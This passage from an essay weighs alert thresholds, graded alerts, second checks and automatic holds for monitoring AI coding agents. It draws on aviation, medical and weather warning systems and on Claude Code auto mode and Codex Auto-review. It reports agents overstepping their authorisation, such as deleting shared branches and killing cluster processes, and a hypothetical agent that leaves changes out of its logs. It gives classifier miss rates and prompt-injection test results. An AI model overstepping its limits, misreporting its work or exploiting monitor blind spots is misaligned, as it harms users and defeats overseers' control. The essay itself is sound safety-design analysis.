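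Compared with the red alert, NEWS2 at 7 or more finds 24 more of every 100 deteriorations and adds about 190 false alerts, or eight for each additional patient. By the break-even formula, the extra alerts are worthwhile if the benefit of finding one patient in time outweighs the burden of eight needless examinations. For patients on their way to intensive care or death it easily could, provided that staff respond to an alert as carefully when there are 200 false ones as when there are ten. The case for waiting depends on the belief that staff respond less carefully when there are more false alerts. Joshi and colleagues did not test this, because they measured the quality of the predictions, not what staff did with them or whether patients fared better.

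Under the proposal, the model would run alongside NEWS2, which would catch more patients, while the red alert would confirm the urgent ones. In a longer follow-up to September 2025, with 11,048 patients, all the figures were lower. Red alert precision fell to 39% and NEWS2 precision to 11%, so the model kept its relative lead, but a red alert was now more likely to be wrong than right.

The timing of the alerts can support either side. When a patient deteriorated after an alert, the deterioration came within 24 hours for 82% of the model's red alerts, compared with 43% of NEWS2 alerts. The researchers count this in the model's favour, because an alert three or four days ahead may have little to do with the later event. Someone who favours early warning could reply that a few of those earlier alerts gave doctors days to act.

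### Reviewers who gave up on their alerts

Delphi, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, checks public health data for outbreaks and reporting errors, and three reviewers do the daily work. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025; not the Wigan researcher Joshi) reports that the group tried conventional software that raised an alert whenever a new value was far from its recent average. With up to five million data points a day, the software produced tens of thousands of alerts daily.

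The reviewers stopped reading the alerts, so the monitor's detection rate no longer mattered. They went back to searching the data by hand and relied on intuition, for example by checking what they had heard about in the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They had given up on the alerts partly because all of them looked equally important. When the first few turned out to be dull, a reviewer could not tell whether the day was calm or someone had set the thresholds badly.

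The group replaced the thresholds with a ranking. The software now sorts the data by how unusual they are, and reviewers work down from the top until the entries no longer seem worth their time. Over a three-month evaluation, they recorded events 54 times as fast as by manual inspection, with up to 49 in a session where they had previously found one or two. The evaluation did not test a smaller, more precise set of alerts. The system's developers ran it themselves with very few reviewers, and the number of events recorded does not show how many they still missed. The group's experience with thresholds is better evidence for waiting, since too many alerts led people to abandon the whole system. The results with the ranking suggest that a designer can protect reviewers' attention by sorting the cases, without waiting for stronger evidence about each one.

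### The second that Uber's test car waited

The main objection to waiting is that the harm may happen before the warning. On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

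The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's engineers had found that the car's software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and they did not want the car to brake or swerve violently for no reason. They therefore built in "action suppression", which held back the car's braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. In the Herzberg crash, the operator got no alert during that second. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to use, and the car hit Herzberg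 at about 39 miles per hour.

During the second in which the software suppressed braking, the car travelled about 19 metres, more than four-fifths of the distance it had left. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of that second would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour, or 27 if the brakes took 0.3 seconds to act. Uber had also programmed the car to slow down gently and warn the operator whenever full braking could no longer prevent a collision. The software had already lost 4.4 seconds because it could not reliably identify what it had detected.

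People who favour precision reply that Uber's design delayed braking without a fallback. The engineers relied on the operator to act while the car waited, but she had been looking at her phone, and she got no alert when the one-second delay began. Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but this was inactive while Uber's system drove. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. On this account, the crash shows the need for a working backup during the wait, but not that a system should act on every weak signal, since a car that braked hard for every false detection would endanger the people behind it.

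The reply is fair, but it justifies waiting only when the system can tell roughly how much time is left. The Conflict Probe can hold back a doubtful alert because it can predict roughly when the aircraft will meet, and it stops waiting at the latest ten minutes before then. Uber's software applied the same one-second delay however little time remained. A better rule would have skipped the delay with 1.2 seconds to go, but the earlier seconds would still have been lost because the software had not predicted a collision. A monitor on an AI agent often can't predict when harm will occur either. Aircraft have flight plans, but an agent that has just picked up new credentials may use them in an hour, or delete a database in the next nine seconds.

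## The case for graded alerts and second checks

With a single threshold, a reviewer gets the same alert whether an action looks slightly suspicious or almost certainly harmful. Some designers think this is a mistake. When the evidence is weak, they would send a quiet notice, such as a line in a list that the reviewer reads when convenient. They would interrupt the reviewer only when the evidence is strong, as the Wigan hospital model does with its amber and red alerts. Others would have a second program check each suspicious action before a person hears about it.

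Both thresholds from the file server can run at once. The higher one produces 27 interrupting alerts a day, 7 of them for harmful actions. Another 182 actions a day pass only the lower threshold and become quiet notices. Of these, 2.5 are harmful, or about one in 73. The two grades together include the same 9.5 harmful actions as the lower threshold alone.

Grading saves work only if reviewers spend less time on the quiet notices. At 90 seconds each, 182 notices would take more than four and a half hours, but at five seconds each they would take 15 minutes. The extra catches would then be worthwhile if B, the benefit of stopping one harmful action, outweighs the effort of about four full reviews. With full reviews, B had to outweigh the effort of 72. But reviewers have to pick out one harmful action among 72 harmless ones, spending only five seconds on each. If they can't, they lose the 2.5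 extra catches, and the system does no better than the higher threshold alone.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be true

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which use colour or wording to show how likely a real problem is. Later researchers tested whether people use this information.

In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) had 30 students do two tasks from an aviation test battery while an engine monitor raised 100 alarms in half an hour, only 18 of them true. In one session, all the alarms looked alike. In the other, 16 were red, 14 of them true, and 84 were yellow, 4 of them true. The students knew these odds in advance.

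When the alarms looked alike, the students responded to 56% of the true ones and 54% of the false ones. With two colours, they responded to 80% of the true alarms and 27% of the false ones, and the gain on true alarms was larger when the students were busy. These averages are consistent with students answering nearly every red alarm and about a quarter of the yellow ones.

Ignoring most yellow alarms was reasonable in that experiment, because a student lost three points for ignoring a true alarm and one for a needless check. But by the break-even formula, an alarm with a 5% chance of being true is worth checking whenever the benefit of catching a real problem is more than about 20 times the harm of a false alarm. Preventing the loss of a project folder could easily be worth that much.

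*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, a Berlin study by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, compared alerts with one, two and three grades, each shown to a different group of students. The 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing sums to order supplies while a monitor checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The monitor flagged the same 68 containers for every group. Students had five seconds to repair each container or leave it alone, with only the monitor to go on.

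| Grades | Alert | Number of alerts | Precision | Alerts answered with a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions, and those with three grades made the fewest. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The groups did not differ significantly in how many faulty containers they missed, which is the more serious error. About six of the 30 faulty containers triggered yellow alerts, which the three-grade group almost never answered.

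### Do people ignore the lower grade?

The three-grade group treated yellow almost like green, the signal for a good container. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspected that the students had turned the system back into one with a single, higher threshold. A follow-up in the same laboratory included a group with that kind of threshold, at which 69% of the alerts were true. Those students answered nearly every alert and missed fewer faulty containers than any other group, although their monitor missed more.

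That result favours waiting for better evidence over grading alerts, but almost a third of the containers were faulty, so a higher threshold could make most alerts true and still catch most of the faults. On the file server, harmful actions are so rare that most alerts are false even at the higher threshold, which already misses three harmful actions in ten.

People are less likely to ignore lower-grade warnings when they can check them. In an earlier experiment with the same plant, students who could not check responded to 99% of the alarms but only 31% of the lower-grade warnings. Other students could open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. They opened it for 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms, and for the remaining alarms they repaired the container without checking. They made no more mistakes than students with a single grade of alert, who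 checked nearly everything, and they got more of the ordering work done.

This version is closer to the real job because a reviewer on the file server can also look before deciding. But the picture took only a moment to read and removed all doubt, and 29% of the warnings were true. On the file server, the reviewer finds one harmful action in 73 notices and may have to message the folder's owner about each one, so there is much less reason to keep looking.

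Grading can also worsen performance. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who kept a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft. Adding a "maybe" grade brought no general benefit. In one experiment it made tracking about 7% less accurate, and in the other it slowed responses to visual alerts when tracking was difficult. About half of the aircraft in these experiments were on conflicting courses and more than 70% of the ordinary alerts were true, so there was less distrust for grading to reduce. The "maybe" grade also covered only close calls that even a careful pilot would struggle to judge.

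Graded alerts may be easier to use when the grade rises as a danger grows. Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004) tested warnings about a braking vehicle ahead on drivers using an in-car email system. Graded warnings led to a greater safety margin than single-stage ones and fewer inappropriate responses to nuisance warnings. In a second experiment, drivers also trusted them more. A driver who gets a mild warning can look up at the road at once, but the reviewer on the file server has no equally quick way to see whether a folder matters.

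### Tornado watches and warnings

The US National Weather Service grades its storm forecasts by time as well as confidence. Its Storm Prediction Center publishes outlooks up to eight days ahead. When dangerous storms look likely, it issues a watch for a large area, usually for four to eight hours. A local office issues a warning for a much smaller area, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. People have time to prepare during a watch but should take shelter when the local office issues a warning.

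In *The Influence of Weather Watch Type on the Quality of Tornado Warnings*, Krocak and Brooks (2021) sorted more than 29,000 tornado warnings from October 2007 to December 2017 by the watch in force at the time. Warnings outside any watch had an average lead time of 5.5 minutes. The average was 15.1 minutes inside the most severe type of watch, which forecasters reserve for days when they are confident of several strong tornadoes.

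The detection rate also rose with the severity of the watch. From 2013 to 2017, forecasters warned in advance of 65% of tornadoes inside tornado watches, but only 42% inside severe thunderstorm watches, which they issue when they expect few or no tornadoes. The false-alarm ratio improved much less.

A watch may improve warnings by putting local forecasters on their guard. But the storms that lead to a watch may be easier to recognise, in which case the warnings would have been better anyway. Krocak and Brooks say their data cannot separate these explanations.

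Even if a watch changes nobody's behaviour, it can make a later alert more accurate. Suppose one in 73 agents with a quiet notice goes on to do something harmful. If the monitor then scores a later action on independent evidence, with the same 95% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate as before, its alert has about a 40% chance of being true, compared with 4.5% for an agent with no earlier notice. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same innocent job often explains both signals. For instance, an agent doing a legitimate clean-up will list unfamiliar folders and then delete files.

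An early notice can also shorten the later review. In the deletion example, a reviewer who had looked up the folder's owner when the agent first listed the folder would need less than 90 seconds after the alert. Such preparation answers the plant engineers' objection that the reviewer can do nothing useful at the first sign, but only if notices are few enough for reviewers to prepare for them.

About a quarter of the tornadoes in the study, 3,612 of 14,055, occurred with no watch in force. Local offices can still warn of such tornadoes, and issued 5,681 warnings outside any watch. The watch, as the early grade of alert, adds information but is not required for a later warning.

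### A second automated check

In other systems, the early signal determines whether an action gets a second check. A fast program screens every action and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower program, which clears most of them and sends the rest to a person.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system, which the company introduced in March 2026. Claude Code is a coding agent that by default asks its user to approve commands and file changes. Users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worries that they stop paying close attention. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were harmful.

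In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model makes the decision instead. Actions that only read files skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a fast stage that gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

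On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the fast stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The reasoning stage reduced that to 0.4%. In a separate set of 52 real cases, an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, for example by deleting shared branches of code after a vague request to clean up. The fast stage missed 6.6% of these cases, and the full pipeline missed 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, the fast stage missed 1.8% and the full pipeline missed 5.7%.

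The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

The table applies these rates to the file server's 10,000 daily actions, of which 10 are harmful. The rates come from Claude Code, where a block normally goes back to the agent, but the calculation uses them for a monitor that alerts a reviewer.

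| | Alerts a day | True | False | Precision | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 858 | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 48 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 1.7 |

The reasoning stage removes about 809 false alerts a day and one true alert. At 90 seconds per review, this cuts the reviewer's daily work from more than 21 hours, which is impossible for one person, to about 72 minutes. Even if someone could review all 858 alerts with equal care, using the fast stage alone would be better only if one true alert justified more than about 780 false ones.

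### Misses that the second check cannot recover

The reasoning stage sees only what the fast stage has flagged. The detection rate of the whole pipeline is therefore a product:

detection rate of both stages = detection rate of the fast stage × share of those detections that the reasoning stage keeps.

With Anthropic's figures, the two stages together catch 93.4% × 89% = 83% of harmful actions. Even a perfect reasoning stage could not raise this above 93.4%, because the other 6.6% never reach it. False positive rates multiply in the same way, 8.5% × 4.7% = 0.4%, which is why the arrangement works so well against false alarms. Designers give the fast stage a low threshold because a later check can clear a false alarm but cannot catch an action that the fast stage let through.

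These misses are also hard to find afterwards. On the file server, the fast stage would leave about 9,140 actions a day unflagged, with fewer than one harmful action among them. A reviewer sampling them at random would have to read roughly 14,000 to find one. The American air traffic facilities that review a fifth of their suppressed conflict alerts have far fewer items to search.

The reasoning stage causes the additional misses for a different reason. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. More reasoning about the same words may not establish what the user meant, but the user could explain it in a sentence.

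A second check would be stronger if it brought in new evidence, such as who owns a folder or whether a backup exists. That evidence needs to come from a source the agent can't influence. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool outputs from the classifier so that neither a persuasive agent nor hostile text in a file can cause it to wrongly approve an action. The classifier did worse on the overreach cases when the company included this material.

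Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off approval requests, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully. It advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. For the file server, the comparison depends on how many of the 858 alerts a reviewer would read carefully.

### The time a second check takes

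A second check delays the alert, but it can still get the reviewer to a harmful action sooner. In the deletion example, a ten-second check would use a fifth of the reviewer's 50 spare seconds and remove most of the false alerts that could delay the true one. The check delays only the flagged actions, which are fewer than one in ten.

The delay matters more when the second check has to wait for events. A program that rereads a command needs only computing time, but one that watches what the agent does next may need a minute. In the deletion example, the agent can delete a database in nine seconds, so neither a second check nor a quiet notice helps if the command runs in the meantime. Claude Code avoids this because its classifier decides before each command runs.

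## The case for stopping the action first and reviewing it afterwards

If a monitor can stop an action by itself, nobody has to react before the harm occurs. The monitor places a hold on the action until someone reviews it or a safer action replaces it. The lead time then has to cover only the machine's reaction, so the alert can come later and be based on more evidence.

In the deletion example, the reviewer needs 160 seconds of the four minutes before the harm, so the monitor has to send the alert within the first 80 seconds. If the monitor can cut off the agent's access itself, which takes ten seconds, it can collect evidence for almost 230 seconds. The reviewer can then take an hour to find out whose folder it is, because the folder is safe.

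Stopping an action before reviewing it helps more when a single step causes the harm, as with the call that deleted PocketOS's database. A monitor that checked each call before it ran could have held that one.

### Why warnings failed fighter pilots

The US Air Force turned to automatic intervention after years of trying to warn its F-16 pilots. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they have become disoriented or fainted in a hard turn. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said engineers had put six warning systems on the aircraft, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed.

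An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a conscious one needs it early enough to have time to respond. At that point, many pilots are about to pull up anyway. Pilots found the early warnings annoying and ignored them or switched them off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) add in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that even a pilot who hears the warning may not recognise it or may carry out the escape manoeuvre badly.

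The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, flies the escape manoeuvre itself. Its software holds a digital map of the terrain and constantly calculates the path the jet would follow if it pulled up now. When that path is about to touch the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

To find out how long the system could wait, test pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Burns said that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds, so her team set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. The magazine describes the 1.5 seconds as time to impact, but a diving jet needs room to pull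 out, so the figure is probably the time left before even a perfect pull-up would fail. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the period in which a recovery is no longer a nuisance but still clears the ground.

The system therefore acts only after an attentive pilot would have acted. This delay improves the evidence, because the software has to predict a shorter stretch of flight and the pilot's failure to pull up suggests that the pilot is in trouble. A warning based on that failure would come too late for the pilot to respond.

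Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise rank preventing nuisance above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off if they find it a nuisance, and it can't prevent collisions while it is off.

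Shapiro describes a student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor radioed "recover" with no effect, and then the jet righted itself and climbed. The instructor did not know whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording after the flight, when they had as much time as they wanted to review it.

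Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the totals at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither source reports how often it pulled up needlessly. Interviews with F-16 pilots are reassuring on that point. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots generally trusted the system after its first year and that its activations had not damaged its reputation.

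The same interviews raised a new concern about the pilot's display, where two arrowheads move toward each other as an automatic pull-up approaches. Ho and colleagues found that this cue could change how pilots fly. A pilot who can see how much room is left before the pull-up may use more of it.

### Which actions to hold

A hold suits an irreversible action that can safely wait. The folder deletion qualifies, since an old folder can stay on the server for another day. A message to a customer often does too. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineering manager at the health company Garner Health says he set up Claude Code so that it does not approve emails and chat messages to other people by itself.

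A false hold is usually worse than a false alert, because it stops the agent's work as well as the reviewer's. This raises C in the break-even formula, which calls for a higher threshold. B also rises, because protection no longer depends on how quickly the reviewer notices the alert. Which change matters more depends on what the agent can do while it waits. If it can carry on with other folders, a false hold wastes little more than the reviewer's time.

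Designers can also make the hold less disruptive by changing the action. The file server could move a suspicious folder into a recycle bin for 30 days instead of blocking the deletion. The agent would finish its job and the owner would have time to object, though the space wouldn't be freed until the 30 days were up.

### What happens when nobody answers

A hold with a review window needs a default outcome. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of automation that is still in use. At one level, the computer acts only if a person approves. At the next, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time.

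If nobody responds to the alert about the held deletion, the command stays blocked under the first rule and runs under the second. Auto-GCAS also acts if the pilot doesn't make its automatic pull-up unnecessary within a limited time, but the pull-up is the protective action. Uber's test car, by contrast, kept driving during its one-second delay while the operator did nothing.

The choice depends on the two possible mistakes. Let H be the loss if a harmful command runs, D the loss if a harmless one stays blocked, and p the probability that the command is harmful. Refusal is the better default if

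p × H > (1 − p) × D.

At the file server's lower threshold, where 4.5% of alerts are true, refusing every unanswered request is better if H is more than about 21 times D. At the higher threshold, where 26% are true, H only needs to be more than about three times D. A more accurate monitor therefore makes refusal easier to justify. For the deletion, refusing is better at either threshold, because losing a month's work is far worse than another day with a full disk.

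Approving actions by default when no one responds also gives the least protection at night and during a flood of alerts, when reviewers are least likely to answer in time. But a missing answer doesn't show whether the action was dangerous, and a log that records it as a refusal would mislead later readers. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second program reviews some actions and can also time out. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex reports these timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

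### Blocks and fallbacks in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the refusal first and usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

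Any allowed action resets the count of three, according to Claude Almanac, an unofficial copy of the product's documentation from April 2026. If no user is present, repeated blocks end the session, so the default is refusal and the agent cannot keep trying indefinitely.

While an action stays blocked, the agent's next steps help show whether a person needs to review it. If the agent drops the action and moves on to something harmless, a review may be unnecessary. If it makes three blocked attempts in a row, either it keeps trying something outside its task or the classifier keeps blocking a legitimate action by mistake, and a person can resolve either problem. Three unrelated classifier errors in a row would be very rare, since the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

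Further attempts also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake, so a block does not end the risk. The classifier missed 17% of the overreach cases in that test. If three harmful attempts each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time, possibly before the user heard about any of them. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts by the same agent resemble each other.

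The hold can still prevent large losses. In one session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran.

### Did auto mode reduce harm?

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows of live data from a business's production database.

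At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its pipeline flagged manual and auto mode sessions. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode do more between interruptions. Then about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions would involve serious harm, compared with about 7 of every 10,000 in auto mode. Auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm if the pipeline flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

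Users also chose which mode to work in. Someone changing a production system has good reason to approve each step by hand, and mistakes there are more serious. Manual sessions could therefore contain more severe harm even if both modes were equally safe. The grades may also be unreliable, since a model assigned them and Anthropic doesn't report that people checked them.

Manual approval often involved little checking. Users approved 97% of requests, and about half of those who used the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode may well be safer than manual approval as most people practise it. In a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers, it caught more dangerous commands than people did. But a careful reviewer could do better than the average user in either comparison.

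### Tests by outside groups

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, test auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The stronger version caught about half of the attacks the earlier one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier one had caught. Across the unseen attacks and those Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

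Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or other material it reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

The zero is weak evidence of the hold's value, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks. The OpenAI model's results are more informative. With full access and no automated reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, so Auto-review was associated with a drop of about two-thirds. Anthropic commissioned this test and published both sets of results, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before publication.

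### How OpenAI times its checks

Codex limits the number of reviews by running most actions in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage the agent can do outside it. A separate agent, Auto-review, reviews only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. In a sample of internal use from March 2026, OpenAI found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of these requests and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. Together, these figures imply that roughly 8% of actions needed a review. OpenAI also reports that sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

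After repeated refusals, Codex warns the user and ends the agent's current turn, whereas Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the retry still goes through the automated reviewer. This keeps a hurried approval from also permitting similar actions.

OpenAI has also monitored its own employees' coding agents after they acted. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months and tens of millions of recorded sessions, about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. But the actions have already finished by then, so an investigation cannot prevent them. A faster monitor could eventually check actions before they run.

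OpenAI accepted that a different tool, which looks for faults in code, would find somewhat fewer of them in return for fewer false reports. The company reasoned that people bypass a defence that is slow or noisy. The Air Force put avoiding interference above preventing collisions for much the same reason.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping an action is not always safe. The automatic pull-up that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground could put it in the path of another aircraft. According to Air Force Magazine, engineers therefore gave a companion system nine escape manoeuvres, and then had to decide which system should take priority when the two conflicted. Stopping an agent can cause similar problems. If a hold interrupts an agent halfway through moving a database, some records may be in the old place and some in the new, and users may be unable to reach either set.

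Delay can also cause harm. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at a networking company, presents a hypothetical agent that repairs a network fault at 2 a.m. and leaves a report for the morning. Holding the repair until someone woke up would prolong the outage for hours. If the repair is easy to reverse, D is larger than H and the agent should go ahead.

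The same piece describes a hypothetical second agent that makes three broader changes along the way and leaves them out of its logs, so the person reviewing the logs in the morning doesn't notice them. Reviewing actions afterwards works only if the record is complete. It would be safer for the network to keep that record itself than to rely on the agent's summary.

Holds can also pile up. Suppose the file server's 209 daily alerts arrive evenly around the clock, each one places a hold, and a single reviewer works eight hours a day. About 140 held actions will be waiting when the shift begins. At 90 seconds each, with new ones still arriving, the reviewer needs about four and a half hours to catch up. At the higher threshold, which produces 27 alerts a day, only 18 would be waiting, and clearing them would take less than half an hour. Returning blocked actions to the agent avoids most of the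 queue but leaves fewer decisions to a person.

The comparison with the F-16 is weakest for harmful actions that the monitor misses. A pilot is normally flying the jet, with Auto-GCAS as a backup, so a crash requires both to fail. In auto mode, an action that the classifier allows runs immediately, and the user may not see it until after it has caused harm.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode for such work and checks each of the agent's actions. Users can also keep auto mode on and write rules that always require approval for particular actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies those rules before the classifier, so a production change can wait for a person's approval even if the classifier would have allowed it.

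## How much accuracy does waiting buy?

A monitor that can place a hold has more time to collect evidence than one that can only alert a reviewer, but the designer of either needs to know how much accuracy extra time adds. According to a statistical formula, under ideal conditions each additional wait of a certain fixed length makes false alarms ten times rarer. Real warning systems usually gain less, because successive readings tend to repeat some of the same information and a stricter rule also misses some real events.

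### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the file server's monitor checks once a minute whether an agent has opened a folder it had not used before. An agent on task does this in 20% of minutes, and one that has strayed does it in 40%. A minute with a new folder is twice as likely if the agent has strayed, and a minute without one is three-quarters as likely. Multiplying these ratios over successive minutes shows how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other. Adding their logarithms is equivalent, so the monitor adds 0.69 (ln 2) for each minute with a new folder and subtracts 0.29 for each minute without one.

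The statistician Abraham Wald turned this sum into a test in the 1940s. In his sequential probability ratio test, the sum starts at zero and the monitor takes readings until it reaches one of two limits. At the upper limit the monitor concludes that the agent has strayed, and at the lower limit that it has not. An upper limit of 4.6, which is ln 100, keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 in 100, and a limit of 6.9 keeps it below 1 in 1,000. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain in *Beyond boundaries* (2024) that if the readings are independent, no other test with the same error limits needs fewer of them on average, whichever conclusion is right.

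Wald's test assumes that the agent has either strayed from the start or not at all. An agent that works properly for three hours and then goes wrong would by then have a sum far below zero, if the test had not already cleared it. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page solved this by never letting the sum fall below zero. His procedure is called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives it in this form:

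Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ) ÷ p₀(xₙ)))

Here xₙ is the latest reading, p₁ is its probability after the change and p₀ is its probability before. The monitor issues an alert when S reaches the threshold. If an agent opens a new folder in the first, third and fourth minutes but not in the second, S goes from 0 to 0.69, 0.41, 1.10 and 1.79. While the agent does its job, the readings lower S by about 0.09 a minute on average, so S keeps returning to zero. Once the agent strays, they raise S by about 0.10 a minute on average.

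### The price of a tenfold cut in false alarms

That average rise of 0.10 a minute is the information gained per unit of time, D. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how quickly any procedure could react to a change. He judged each one by its worst case, the average delay when the change comes at the least convenient moment. If T is the mean time between false alarms and T is long, then

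shortest achievable mean delay ≈ ln(T) ÷ D.

Page's procedure achieves this. According to *Change-point detection for Lévy processes*, George Moustakides proved 15 years after Lorden that the procedure is the best possible for any limit on false alarms, not only a very strict one.

The table applies the formula to one reading a minute, so a false alarm once a day means T = 1,440.

| One false alarm every | Delay, D = 0.1 a minute | Delay, D = 0.2 a minute |
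|---|---|---|
| Day | 73 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 10 days | 96 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 100 days | 119 minutes | 59 minutes |

With D = 0.1, each tenfold cut in false alarms delays the alert by another 23 minutes. The added accuracy is worth the wait if the harm is a day away, but useless if it is an hour away.

The 23 minutes is more reliable than the delays themselves. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) states the guarantee behind the formula, that a threshold of ln T keeps false alarms at least T apart on average. The true interval can be several times longer. A designer who measured it could lower the threshold and shorten all the delays, but the gap between rows would stay about the same.

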